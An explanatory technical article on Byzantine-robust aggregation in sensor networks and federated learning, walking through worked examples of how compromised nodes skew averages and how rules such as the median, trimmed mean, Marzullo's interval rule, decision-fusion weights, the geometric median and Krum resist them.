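# Byzantine-robust aggregation in distributed and federated sensing

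## Why one compromised sensor can mislead a whole network

A sensor network is a set of devices, called nodes, that measure their surroundings and report the results to a computer, which combines them. Engineers have proposed such networks for monitoring the environment, checking the structural health of buildings, and burglar and fire alarms. The computer is called the fusion centre, or the server when the nodes are training a machine-learning model together. It combines the reports using a function called the aggregation rule, which is usually the average. Byzantine-robust aggregation is the study of rules that can replace the average when some nodes may send false reports, because an attacker controls them or because they have broken down.

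Averaging is popular because it cancels most random error. Suppose 100 thermometers measure the same air and each is off by about 1 degree in a random direction. Their average is off by only about 0.1 degree, because the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of sensors. This works only if the errors are independent and not biased high or low, so averaging does not cancel the error in a reading that someone has chosen on purpose.

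### A lighter under one thermostat

*Resilient Aggregation in Sensor Networks* (Wagner, 2004) illustrates the problem with a large office building. A control system measures the temperature in every room, computes the average, and turns on the air conditioning when the average passes a threshold. An occupant who likes the cold holds a cigarette lighter under one sensor. That sensor's reading rises by hundreds of degrees, which pushes the average past the threshold and turns on the air conditioning.

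Suppose a building has 20 rooms, each with a thermometer reading 21 °C, and cooling starts when the average reaches 24 °C. If someone holds a lighter to one thermometer and raises its reading by 200 degrees, the average rises by 200/20 = 10 degrees, to 31 °C. In a network of n nodes, changing the first reading from x₁ to x₁* moves the average from y to y + (x₁* − x₁)/n. An attacker can therefore shift the average by δ by adding nδ to a single reading. In the 20-room building, a shift of 4 degrees, enough to start the cooling, takes 80 extra degrees on one thermometer.

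Heating one sensor with a lighter would not work in a much larger network. Shifting the average of 1,000 rooms by 4 degrees requires a single reading that is 4,000 degrees too high, which no flame can produce. But an attacker who has taken control of the node's electronics can transmit a reading of 4,021, because averaging doesn't limit the value of any single report.

Encryption does not stop a compromised sensor from corrupting the average. Wagner assumes every node has its own secure channel to the fusion centre, and the attack still succeeds because the false value arrives over a valid channel. He compares this to a group of cryptographers who compute their average salary with a protocol that reveals nothing else. One of them can still ruin the result by entering an absurd salary. A better protocol cannot fix this, because the problem is the choice of the average itself.

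Something like the lighter example may have happened in Paris in April 2026. According to the TV station KEYT, the official reading for Paris on 6 April reached 22 °C after an afternoon that had averaged 18 °C, and a user of the betting site Polymarket won $14,000 on that figure. On 15 April the sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport reached 22 °C again. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that a bettor staked $119 on the second spike and made $21,398, and that an analysis by the firm Bubblemaps found no such jump at any other station in the area. The French weather service complained to the airport police. People on online forums suspected a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer, but the cause was still unconfirmed in late April.

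The Polymarket bets depended on one sensor, so a 4-degree error in its reading would have shifted the result by the full 4 degrees. In an average over ten stations, the same error would have shifted the result by 0.4 degrees. Polymarket has since switched to another single sensor, at Paris–Le Bourget Airport.

### One round of federated learning

Many networks cannot send raw readings because the data may be too large or too private to upload. In federated learning, the nodes keep their data and send only updates to a shared model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method at Google for data held on mobile phones. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) widened the definition to cover small groups of organisations, such as hospitals, as well as huge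 numbers of devices.

A model here is a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights. A loss function measures how badly the model predicts on some set of data. The gradient of the loss is a vector that gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up, so training moves the weights a small step against the gradient, over and over. One round goes like this:

1. The server chooses which nodes will take part. With phones it may pick only those that are idle and on unmetered wi-fi, two of the criteria in *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025).
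2. The server sends the current weights, w, to the chosen nodes.
3. Each node i computes the gradient gᵢ of the loss on its own data.
4. Each node returns gᵢ to the server. This vector is its update.
5. The server averages the updates, usually giving nodes with more data more weight, and computes the new model as w − η × (average of the gᵢ). The number η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

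In a simple example, a model has a single weight, w = 2.0, and a learning rate of 0.1. Three nodes with equal amounts of data compute gradients of 1.0, 1.4 and 0.6. The average is 1.0, so the new weight is 2.0 − 0.1 × 1.0 = 1.9.

Nodes often take several training steps locally before replying, and return their updated weights instead of a gradient. McMahan and colleagues found that this cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. The server still averages the weights it receives. Avent and colleagues roughly estimated in 2019 that training on phones typically involves 50 to 5,000 devices in each round and 500 to 10,000 rounds.

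Averaging fails here as it does for thermometers. Suppose an attacker controls the third node and wants the average to be −5. The other two gradients add up to 2.4, so the attacker sends −17.4. The average is then (1.0 + 1.4 − 17.4)/3 = −5 and the new weight is 2.5, which moves the model five times as far as in the honest round, in the wrong direction.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general version. Let the server combine the updates V₁, …, Vₙ into the sum λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ, where the coefficients are any fixed numbers other than zero, and let U be whatever vector the attacker would like the server to use. An attacker who holds node n sends

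Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

and the sum comes out as exactly U. This works for a model with one weight or a billion. Weighting the nodes by how much data they have gives no protection, and neither does any other fixed weighting. A rule that withstands even one such node has to treat each report differently depending on what the others contain.

### What counts as a Byzantine node

A Byzantine node, or compromised node, is one that may send anything, for any reason, such as an attacker rewriting its software or a process on it stalling. It may also send nothing, in which case the server in Blanchard and colleagues' model records a vector of zeros and continues. An honest node measures, computes and reports as the protocol specifies, even if what it measures is unusual.

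Noise affects every honest node. It is usually small and has no preferred direction, and averaging is a good remedy for it.

A random fault can distort an average as much as an attack. A thermometer stuck at −40 °C drags the average down just as a malicious report would, but the stuck value does not depend on what the other thermometers report or on which rule the server uses. An attacker can choose a value based on both. Wagner points out that a rule that withstands Byzantine nodes also withstands random faults, because a Byzantine node might send any value that a random fault could produce. However, a defense against random faults does not necessarily withstand Byzantine nodes. A check for frozen or impossible readings will catch the stuck thermometer but miss an attacker who sends 26 °C with a little plausible jitter.

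The thermometer above the lighter is harder to classify. Its software is intact, its encryption keys are safe, and it accurately reports the temperature of its sensing element, so it strictly meets the definition of an honest node. Yet someone else has chosen its reading, and tamper-proof packaging does not prevent that. Wagner counts the measurement as compromised, which is sensible when counting how many bad reports a rule must tolerate. But this somewhat overstates the attacker's power, because a flame can only raise the temperature, and only by a limited amount. In federated learning, a camera with a misleading picture in front of it still computes a correct gradient from that picture, so the attacker has much less control over the resulting vector than someone who writes the vector directly.

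### What the proofs assume about the attacker

A guarantee requires some limit on the attacker, usually that at most f of the n nodes are compromised. The server does not know which nodes these are; if it did, it could remove their influence by giving them a coefficient of zero. Wagner had in mind one, two or three captured sensors, not half the network. No rule that uses only the reports can give a guarantee once half the nodes are compromised. If five of ten thermometers in a room report 20 °C and the other five report 30 °C, the server receives the same ten numbers whichever five are compromised, so it cannot tell which temperature is correct.

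Within that limit, the assumptions mostly favour the attacker. A single attacker controls all the compromised nodes, knows the aggregation rule, and sees every honest report of the round before choosing what those nodes will report. Wagner considered it unrealistic for an attacker to see every report, and thought it more plausible that an attacker sees only the readings of captured sensors. However, the difference in power was negligible for the rules he studied, so he kept the stronger attacker to simplify the definitions.

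The fusion centre is assumed to be trustworthy. Wagner argued that a network has few base stations, so its owner can afford to put them in tamper-resistant cases or locked rooms. Blanchard and colleagues suggest running copies of the server on several machines, so that the failure of one does not bring down the system.

These assumptions look less likely to hold in current deployments. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways in which small connected devices break them. An attacker may register many false identities, which raises the number of compromised nodes without capturing any real device. Gateways, which sit between devices and the server, may combine several devices' updates before passing them on, so capturing one gateway amounts to capturing all the devices behind it. (Wagner's separate channel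 for each sensor rules this out.) The server may also be only partly trustworthy.

Avent and colleagues note that when the devices are phones, the server generally can't address a particular one, and each phone will probably take part in a training task only once, so the server can't build a record of which phones misbehave. The designer therefore has to guess f, and the guarantee no longer holds if more than f phones misbehave.

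### Why agreement is a different problem

The word "Byzantine" comes from a puzzle that Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease published in 1982. Several generals surround a city and must either all attack or all retreat. They communicate by messenger, but some of the generals are traitors who may tell different colleagues different things. If the messages are unsigned, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only when fewer than a third of the generals are traitors.

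The case of three generals with one traitor shows where the one-third limit comes from. The commander tells B to attack. C then tells B that the commander ordered C to retreat. Either the commander gave two different orders or C is misreporting, and B cannot tell which. With unforgeable signatures, C can no longer alter the commander's order, so this doubt is removed and the limit no longer applies.

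That limit does not apply to a network with a trusted fusion centre. All reports go to one recipient, so no node can play two recipients off against each other. What remains is whether the reported values are any good, and agreement protocols do not address that. A traitor who tells every general the same falsehood has not prevented them from agreeing. The 20 thermostats could run a flawless agreement protocol, settle on one list of readings with 221 °C in it, and still compute an average of 31 °C. (Nodes in a network with no centre face both problems at once.)

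Blanchard and colleagues considered two ways to use agreement among the machines to protect machine learning. In the first, the machines agree on a sample of data and each repeats the whole computation, but this defeats the purpose of sharing the work. In the second, they agree on an update that one of them proposes, but they cannot check that the proposer computed it from real data, and the proposer may be compromised.

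### Honest nodes with different data

Thermometers in one room should agree apart from noise, but cameras in different buildings should differ even when they all work correctly. Suppose ten honest cameras jointly train a model that finds people in pictures. Nine hang in bright office corridors and the tenth in a dim warehouse, where the workers wear helmets and forklifts block the view. The warehouse pictures come from a different distribution, so the gradient computed from them differs too. For one weight, the office cameras might return values near 1 while the warehouse camera returns −3.

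Data like these are heterogeneous, often called "non-IID" (not independent and identically distributed). The cameras may see different things, or the same things in different light, and may hold very different numbers of pictures. The correct label can also differ between buildings, since a person on the stairs at three in the morning might be a cleaner in one and an intruder in another. Collecting more data does not remove these differences. With a million pictures, the noise in the warehouse camera's gradient would almost disappear, but the value would still be −3.

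If the warehouse camera were replaced by a tenth office camera, controlled by an attacker and returning −3 to damage the model, the server would receive the same ten numbers as before. A rule that discards the outlier would stop this attack, but in the earlier case it would discard the network's only information about warehouses.

Early work on robust training set this difficulty aside. Blanchard and colleagues assumed that all honest machines draw their samples from the same distribution. They also listed biases in how data are spread across machines among the causes of Byzantine failure, which would make the warehouse camera faulty. A year earlier, McMahan and colleagues had made non-IID data a defining property of federated learning. The defences and the setting that most needed them therefore started from incompatible assumptions, and the conflict remains. Dang and colleagues observe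 that many robust rules still rely on honest updates lying close together, and that when the data differ severely, honest updates can look like outliers even without an attack.

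## Combining single readings and yes/no reports

Nodes in many sensor networks send one number, such as a temperature, or one bit, such as whether a radio band is in use, instead of training a model. Statisticians were studying how to average data with a few gross errors long before such networks existed, and Wagner applied their methods to sensors.

### How far a few false readings can move an estimate

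The breakdown point of an aggregation rule is the fraction of compromised nodes at which an attacker can make the error arbitrarily large. The average has a breakdown point of 0, since one compromised node is enough in a network of any size. The median, the middle value in the sorted list of readings, has a breakdown point of 1/2. If 49 of 100 sensors report a million degrees, the median still falls among the honest readings.

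Wagner's (k, α)-resilience measures how much damage an attacker can do with k compromised nodes, even when k is too few to reach the breakdown point. A rule's typical error is the square root of the average squared distance between its output and the true value. The rule is (k, α)-resilient if the worst attack on k readings multiplies this error by at most α. An α of 2, for example, means that an attack can at most double the error. Because α is relative to the error without an attack, a low α does not show that a rule is accurate. A rule that always outputs 20 °C has an α of exactly 1 because no attack can change its output, however far that output is from the true temperature.

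Suppose 100 thermometers measure air at 21 °C, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 1 °C, and an attacker controls five of them. Replacing five low readings with high ones moves the median up five places in the sorted list, however high the false readings are. Near the middle of the list, neighbouring readings are about 2.507σ/100 = 0.025 °C apart, so five places amount to 0.125 °C. The median's ordinary error is 1.253σ/√100, which is also 0.125 °C. The combined error, the square root of the sum of their squares, is 0.177 °C, so α is about 1.41.

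In general, the median's α is about √(1 + 4k²/n). The same five nodes among 10,000 would give an α of only 1.005. Wagner's printed formula omits n because of an error in the paper's appendix about the spacing between sorted Gaussian readings.

The table compares the rules on the 100 thermometers.

| Rule | Ordinary error | Largest shift by five compromised nodes | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|
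| Minimum | not an estimate of the typical reading | unlimited, downwards | 0 |
| Average | 0.10 °C | unlimited | 0 |
| Average truncated to 0–50 °C | 0.10 °C | about 1.5 °C | none, as the error is always bounded |
| 5%-trimmed average | just over 0.10 °C | about 0.2 °C | 0.05 |
| Median | 0.125 °C | 0.125 °C | 0.5 |

Truncation replaces any reading outside a fixed range with the nearest limit of the range. Wagner measures the precision of the result by the number of levels an observer can tell apart, which is the width of the range divided by the typical error. With limits of 0 and 50 °C and a typical error of 0.1 °C, that is 50/0.1 = 500 levels without an attack. Wagner's bound on α is 1 + 500 × 5/100 = 26, which leaves about 500/26 ≈ 19 levels under attack. The bound is about twice as high as it needs to be when the true value lies in the middle of the range. A range of 15 to 27 °C would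 weaken the attacker, but the network would report 27 °C on a day when the air reached 35 °C.

Trimming discards the highest 5% and the lowest 5% of the readings and averages the rest. If five of 100 nodes report absurdly high values, trimming removes all five. The average still rises a little, because trimming also removes the five lowest honest readings but none of the highest honest ones. A sixth compromised node would leave one false value in the average, and the error would again have no limit. The designer therefore has to trim from each end at least the fraction of readings that the attacker might control.

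Some rules fall between the average and the median. One is the Hodges–Lehmann estimator, which averages every pair of readings and takes the median of those averages. With clean data it is almost as accurate as the average. Its breakdown point is 0.293, because when that fraction of readings is false, half of all pairs contain at least one false reading.

The count of nodes reporting 1 is a truncated sum. If the centre rejects everything except 0 and 1, k compromised nodes can change the count by at most k. When 100 nodes each independently have an even chance of reporting 1, the count's standard deviation is √(100 × ½ × ½) = 5, so five compromised nodes can shift the count by at most one standard deviation.

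### Readings with an error range

Some sensors report an interval. A thermometer accurate to within 1 °C that reads 21 °C would report the interval from 20 to 22 °C. If at most f of n sensors are compromised and every honest interval contains the true value, then the true value lies in at least n − f of the intervals. Keith Marzullo used this fact in a 1990 rule, in which the centre finds every point that at least n − f intervals cover and outputs the smallest interval containing all those points.

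That output always contains the true value. When f is less than half of n, an attacker also has limited power to widen it, because each end must lie inside at least one honest interval. At least n − f intervals cover each end, and at most f of them are false.

Suppose one of four thermometers may be compromised. The honest ones report 20–22, 21–23 and 21.5–22.5 °C, and the compromised one reports 90–100 °C. Averaging the four midpoints would give 40 °C. Only the points from 21.5 to 22 lie in at least three intervals, so Marzullo's rule outputs 21.5–22 °C and the false report has no effect. If a more careful attacker reports 22.2–26 °C instead, the points from 22.2 to 22.5 also lie in three intervals, and the output widens to 21.5–22.5 °C, which still contains the true temperature.

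Richard Brooks and S. Sitharama Iyengar published an extension in 1996 that also gives a single best estimate. It averages the midpoints of the regions that enough intervals cover, giving more weight to regions that more intervals cover. In the example, the regions are 21.5–22 and 22.2–22.5, each covered by three intervals, so the estimate is (21.75 + 22.35)/2 = 22.05 °C. Brooks and Iyengar designed the algorithm for nodes that exchange intervals among themselves, with fewer than a third compromised, but a fusion centre can run the same calculation.

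Both methods rely on each sensor's stated accuracy being correct. A thermometer that reports a range of 20–20.5 when the air is at 21.7 counts as one of the f faulty sensors even if nobody has tampered with it, and a network of four can tolerate only one.

### Weighting sensors by how well they agree

The rules so far treat every sensor alike, however it has behaved in the past. Iterative filtering gives more weight to sensors whose readings have stayed close to the consensus. Rezvani, Ignjatovic and colleagues (2013), in *Secure Data Aggregation Technique for Wireless Sensor Networks*, describe a common version, which works on a block of consecutive readings from each sensor:

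1. Give every sensor the same weight.
2. Compute the weighted average of the readings at each moment.
3. For each sensor, compute d, the average squared distance between its readings and those weighted averages.
4. Set the sensor's new weight to 1/d, and return to step 2 until the averages stop changing.

Rezvani and colleagues traced the calculation using temperatures from an Intel laboratory. Eight honest sensors reported between 19.0 and 20.4 °C, with an average of 19.8. Two compromised sensors reported 13.2 and 13.6, which lowered the plain average of all ten to 18.5. After eight rounds, the algorithm had raised the result to 19.4.

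By then the compromised sensors had weights of about 0.3 and one honest sensor had a weight of about 100 billion, so the output was effectively that one sensor's reading. This happens because a sensor close to the average gets more weight, which moves the average closer to it and raises its weight again.

An attacker with three nodes can exploit this feedback. In the second trace, two compromised sensors again reported 13.2 and 13.6, and a third reported 18.45, the average of the other nine readings. Adding a number equal to the average leaves the average unchanged, so the third sensor's reading almost exactly matched the starting estimate. Its weight rose to about 600 million, while no honest sensor's weight exceeded about 1. The algorithm converged to 18.45 °C, although the seven honest sensors averaged 19.9 °C.

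The median of the same ten readings is 19.7 °C. The median, though much simpler, does better here because iterative filtering starts from the plain average, which has a breakdown point of 0, and every later round builds on that average.

Rezvani and colleagues therefore give sensors with less noise more weight from the start. They estimate each sensor's constant bias and noise from the differences between pairs of sensors, since the unknown true temperature cancels out. They found that an attacker could still skew the result considerably, so they added a test of the shape of each sensor's errors. Honest errors roughly follow a bell curve, while a node whose readings have to match a false average exactly produces a different pattern. The centre drops the nodes that fail and recomputes the estimate. An attacker who knew about the test could add bell-shaped noise to the false readings, but the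 colluding node would then match the false average less closely.

### Voting on a yes/no question

In detection, the network only has to decide whether something is present. The usual example is radio, where much of the licensed spectrum is idle at any moment and engineers have proposed letting other devices use a band while its licensed user is silent. Each device measures the energy in the band, compares it with a threshold, and reports 1 for "occupied" or 0 for "free". Sending one bit uses little power or bandwidth.

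Kallas (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks*, a doctoral thesis based on research from the 2010s, describes greedy devices that always report a radio band as occupied so that other devices leave it to them. Other attackers report an occupied band as free, and the devices they mislead then interfere with the licensed user.

The simplest fusion rules count votes. The centre declares the band occupied if at least m of the n nodes report 1. One compromised node can cause a false alarm at any time if m = 1, and can prevent every detection if m = n. A majority rule avoids both extremes, but some applications can't use one. Wagner gives the example of a fire alarm that has to sound as soon as any one sensor detects smoke, so its designers have to accept that an attacker can set it off.

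Suppose five nodes vote by majority and each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong 0.9% of the time. If one node is compromised and always inverts its own decision, the error rate rises to 4.7%. With two such nodes it rises to 22%, even though honest nodes still outnumber compromised ones.

Giving every node an equal vote wastes information when some nodes are more reliable than others. Zeev Chair and Pramod Varshney worked out the best weights in 1986. Let P_d be the probability that a node reports 1 when the band is occupied, and P_fa the probability that it reports 1 when the band is free. A report of 1 adds ln(P_d/P_fa) to a total, and a report of 0 adds ln((1 − P_d)/(1 − P_fa)), which is negative when P_d > P_fa. The centre declares the band occupied if the total exceeds a threshold. The threshold is zero if both states are equally likely and both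 kinds of error are equally serious.

The vote of a node that is right 90% of the time in both states has a weight of ln 9 = 2.20, while that of a node that is right 60% of the time has a weight of ln 1.5 = 0.41. One good node outweighs five poor ones. If all nodes are equally good and their two error rates are equal, the rule becomes a simple majority vote. Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues stress in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026) that the rule is optimal only if the nodes' errors are independent and the centre knows their probabilities.

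Compromised nodes violate the second condition. If a node always inverted a 90% reliable decision and the centre had this information, it would give the node's vote a weight of −2.20, and the vote would be as informative as an honest node's. Without this information, the centre uses a weight of +2.20, and the vote counts in the wrong direction. An attacker who can choose which nodes to capture would start with the most reliable ones.

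### When the votes carry no information

At some fraction of compromised nodes the centre becomes "blind", meaning that the reports tell it nothing and it might as well ignore them. Suppose every node's own decision is right with probability p, whether the band is occupied or free. A fraction β of the nodes are compromised and always invert their decisions, and the centre cannot tell which they are. A report then matches the true state with probability

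(1 − β)p + β(1 − p).

The reports give the centre no information when each is correct with probability 1/2. Setting p − β(2p − 1) equal to 1/2 gives β = 1/2 for any p other than 1/2. With p = 0.9 and β = 0.3, reports are correct 66% of the time, and a large network can still reach a reliable decision.

*Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (Kailkhura, Han and colleagues, 2013) derives a more general formula for the blinding fraction. If compromised nodes turn a 0 into a 1 with probability P₁₀ and a 1 into a 0 with probability P₀₁, the fraction is 1/(P₁₀ + P₀₁). Its minimum is 1/2, when both probabilities are 1. Greedy devices that only turn 0s into 1s would have to make up the entire network to blind the centre.

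Below the blinding fraction, an attacker can sometimes do better by inverting only some reports. Kailkhura and colleagues considered an attacker who doesn't know how many votes the centre requires and so tries to make each report wrong as often as possible. If nodes are 90% reliable and the band is free more than nine times as often as it is occupied, this attacker should invert only the 0s. A 1 is then more likely to be a false alarm than a real detection, so inverting it would usually make the report correct.

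Because p cancels out, poor radio links between the nodes and the centre do not change the blinding fraction either. If a link corrupts one bit in ten, a 90% reliable decision arrives correctly only 82% of the time, but an attacker still has to compromise half the nodes to blind the centre. Similarly, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *Byzantine Attacks in RIS-Enhanced Cooperative Spectrum Sensing* that, for moving devices whose reports pass through relays, the damage depended mainly on the fraction of compromised nodes and not on the changing state of the channels.

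The figure of one half assumes that each compromised node knows only its own measurement. If compromised nodes knew the true state, they could report the opposite every time, and a report would be right with probability (1 − β)p. Setting this to 1/2 gives β = 1 − 1/(2p), which is 44% for p = 0.9 and 17% for p = 0.6. Kallas also reports a blinding fraction of 50% for this case, but the calculation does not support that.

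Colluding nodes can come close to perfect knowledge of the state, which Kailkhura and colleagues call unrealistic. If 44 compromised nodes are each right 90% of the time and take a majority vote among themselves before reporting, they will almost never be wrong about the state. So 44% is the more realistic limit for a network of this quality when an attacker coordinates the compromised nodes.

Sending more than one bit may help. *Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (2013) found a large improvement in security as the number of report levels grew. Suppose each node reports one of four energy levels, and a compromised fraction β of nodes replace their true level with one of the other three at random. The probability of receiving a given level is then its true probability times 1 − 4β/3, plus a constant. The multiplier reaches zero only at β =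 3/4.

This protection depends on the attacker not knowing what the levels mean. The 2013 analysis assumes this, but an attacker who has taken a captured node apart may well know its thresholds. Such an attacker could report "very high" for "very low" and "high" for "low", and if the levels are symmetric between the two states, half the nodes would again be enough.

### Identifying compromised nodes over many votes

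The centre needs a series of votes to identify which nodes send false reports. In one common method, which Kallas describes, the centre makes a decision in each of T time slots, counts how often each node's report disagreed with the decision, and ignores the nodes with too many mismatches. Suppose all nodes detect correctly 90% of the time, but compromised nodes invert their reports. If the centre's decisions are correct, an honest node has about one mismatch in ten slots and a compromised node about nine. The gap shrinks as the compromised fraction approaches one half, because the centre's decisions are then often wrong and honest nodes get mismatches for correct reports.

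Another defence compares each node's reports with the statistics that an honest node should produce. It does not depend on the majority, so it can work even when most nodes are compromised, but it needs a very long record of reports. It also fails if the false reports have the same statistics as honest ones. For example, if the band is occupied half the time, a node that inverts every report sends as many 1s as an honest node.

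Discarding suspect nodes also throws away information, since the centre could reverse the reports of a node that always inverts them. Abrardo, Barni and colleagues (2015), in *Optimum Fusion of Possibly Corrupted Reports for Distributed Detection in Multi-Sensor Networks*, derived a rule that uses all the reports. For each possible sequence of band states, the centre considers every set of nodes that could be compromised and computes how likely the received reports would be. It weights each likelihood by the probability of that set, adds them up, and picks the sequence with the highest total.

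They simulated ten nodes over ten time slots with 40% of the nodes compromised. The centre's error rates depended heavily on what it knew beforehand:

| What the centre knows | Compromised nodes always invert | Compromised nodes invert half the time, at random |
|---|---|---|
| Each node is compromised with probability 0.4 | 26.6% | 1.8% |
| Exactly four nodes are compromised | 0.11% | 1.0% |

The 26.6% arises because the compromised nodes sometimes outnumber the honest ones. If each of ten nodes is compromised with probability 0.4, the probability of this is also about 26.6%, counting a five–five tie as half. In those cases the inverted sequence fits the reports better than the true one, and the centre gets nearly every slot wrong. When the centre knows that exactly four nodes are compromised, it can rule out the inverted sequence.

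Abrardo and colleagues conclude that compromised nodes do the most damage by inverting every report if the centre cannot identify those nodes. If it can, they do the most damage by inverting reports at random, because the centre cannot recover information by reversing random bits.

A real centre is unlikely to have the information needed to achieve these low error rates. Abrardo and colleagues assume that it has both the number of compromised nodes and the rate at which they invert their reports. The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of nodes. There are 210 ways to choose four compromised nodes out of ten, but about 10²⁸ ways to choose 40 out of 100.

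Some recent spectrum-sensing networks train a shared model instead of voting. *Self-Adaptive and Robust Federated Spectrum Sensing without Benign Majority for Cellular Networks* (2025) tested SSVAX, a defence that screens the nodes' model updates. With 70% of the nodes compromised, it detected 100% of the malicious updates in untargeted attacks, which try to make the model worse in general. In attacks aimed at half of the radio channels, it removed most but not all of the malicious updates. These results are consistent with the limit of one half, because that limit applies to guarantees against every possible attack, and the experiment covered only the attacks it tested.

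## Rules that filter whole model updates

A model update is a vector with one number for each weight, often millions. The rules for single readings do not carry over directly, because vectors have no natural order from lowest to highest. The server can sort each coordinate separately or compare whole vectors by the distances between them.

An example with seven nodes training a two-weight model is enough to show how the main rules differ. At most two nodes are compromised, so n = 7 and f = 2.

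| Node | Update |
|---|---|
| A (honest) | (1.0, 1.0) |
| B (honest) | (1.2, 0.9) |
| C (honest) | (0.9, 1.1) |
| D (honest) | (1.1, 1.2) |
| E (honest) | (0.8, 0.8) |
| F and G (compromised) | (10, −10) each |

The five honest updates average (1.0, 1.0), which is the value the server should recover. The plain average of all seven is (3.57, −2.14), so the second weight would move in the wrong direction.

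### Sorting one coordinate at a time

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of all the first coordinates, then of all the second coordinates, and so on. In the example, the first coordinates in order are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 10 and 10, so their median is 1.1. The median of the second coordinates is 0.9, so the output is (1.1, 0.9), a vector that no node sent.

In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), Yin, Chen and colleagues analysed this rule and the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. Dropping two values at each end leaves 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 in the first coordinate and 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 in the second. The output is again (1.1, 0.9), but the two rules agree here only because the three remaining values in each coordinate are evenly spaced.

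Both rules discard individual coordinates rather than whole updates. The trimmed mean used both values from each of A and B, one from each of D and E, and none from C, although C is honest. Treating coordinates separately can also give an odd result without any attack. If three honest nodes send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), their average is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), but their coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so the model does not change.

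These rules are attractive because they take little computation and are easy to understand. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) recommends them for models with few weights, and researchers still build on them. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (2026) offers the two rules as alternatives within a larger training method. In its simulations, 10% or 20% of the nodes were compromised, and in one attack they sent −5 times their true gradient. The error still fell quickly before levelling off, but it remained higher than without an attack.

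### The geometric median

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. For single numbers, it is the ordinary median. An update pulls on the geometric median with the same force at any distance, whereas its pull on the average, which minimises total squared distance, grows with distance. A minority of updates therefore cannot move the geometric median arbitrarily far, so its breakdown point is 1/2.

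No formula gives the geometric median directly, so *FedReFT* (2025), like most work that uses it, relies on an iterative method that Endre Weiszfeld published in 1937:

1. Start from a guess, z.
2. Give each update a weight of 1 divided by its distance from z. (A small minimum distance prevents division by zero.)
3. Compute the weighted average of the updates, make it the new z, and return to step 2.

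In the example, the first three steps from the plain average give (2.24, −0.52), (1.55, 0.33) and (1.24, 0.71), and the method settles at (1.06, 0.94). At that point, F and G each have about 0.2% of the total weight, while A has 39%. The geometric median therefore limits the influence of distant updates without discarding any node.

Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, found that three to five steps gave a good solution, and used three in their experiments. *FedSECA* (2024) also uses three. With so few steps, the result depends heavily on the starting point. If F and G had sent (1,000,000, −1,000,000), three steps from the plain average would have left the result near (25,000, −25,000). The exact geometric median has a breakdown point of 1/2, but taking only a few steps from the plain average lowers it to 0, for the same reason as in the iterative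 filtering of sensor readings. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Machine Learning via Over-the-Air Computation* (2021) instead starts from the current model, which the compromised nodes cannot move during the round.

A server that can read every update can run all the steps itself. Pillutla and colleagues designed their method for a more private system, in which a cryptographic protocol reveals only the average to the server. Each step then requires another exchange with the nodes, so three steps take three times the communication of one. The over-the-air method reduces this communication in wireless networks by having all nodes transmit at once, so that their radio signals add up on the way to the server.

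The private version gives less protection because each node calculates its own weight in step 2, and a compromised node could falsify it. Pillutla and colleagues exclude falsified weights from their guarantee, because no rule that the server builds only from private averages can withstand fully Byzantine nodes.

They tested the method on handwritten characters from 1,000 writers and on Shakespeare's plays, treating each of 628 roles as a node. In one attack, the compromised nodes turned the average into its own negative. Plain averaging then diverged in all but one setting, while the geometric median converged. When the compromised nodes instead trained on inverted images or reversed text, the geometric median helped a simple linear model but made little difference to the neural networks.

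### Krum and Multi-Krum

A server could instead choose the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. This rule withstands one compromised node but not two. Suppose F sends (100, −100) and G sends the average of the other six updates, which is (17.5, −15.8). G's update is then the average of all seven. Since the average minimises the total squared distance, the server picks G.

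Blanchard and colleagues prevented this by ignoring the most distant updates. They named their rule Krum, after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire. It works as follows:

1. Compute the squared distance between every two updates.
2. For each update, add up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. The sum is its score.
3. Output the update with the lowest score.

In the original example, each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to its three nearest neighbours. A's neighbours are C, B and D, at squared distances of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.05, so its score is 0.12. C scores 0.17, D 0.20, B 0.28 and E 0.35. F and G are at distance zero from each other, but the other two neighbours of each are honest updates about 14 away, so they each score about 398. A has the lowest score, so Krum outputs its update, (1.0, 1.0). This equals the honest average only because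 A happens to lie exactly there.

The proof requires n to be greater than 2f + 2, so that each update has more than f neighbours. With nine nodes and f = 4, each update would have only three neighbours. Four compromised nodes could then send identical vectors, each of which would score zero, and the rule would select one of them.

Krum may still choose a compromised update, but only one that lies close to the honest updates. The list of neighbours for each honest update omits f + 1 others, at least one of which is honest, so any compromised update on the list is no farther away than some honest one. This limits the scores of the honest updates, and Krum chooses a compromised update only if its score is at least as low.

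Krum keeps only one node's update, so its output is as noisy as a single update. Multi-Krum reduces this noise by averaging the m updates with the lowest scores. In the example, m = 3 selects A, C and D and gives (1.0, 1.1), while m = 5 gives exactly the average of the honest updates.

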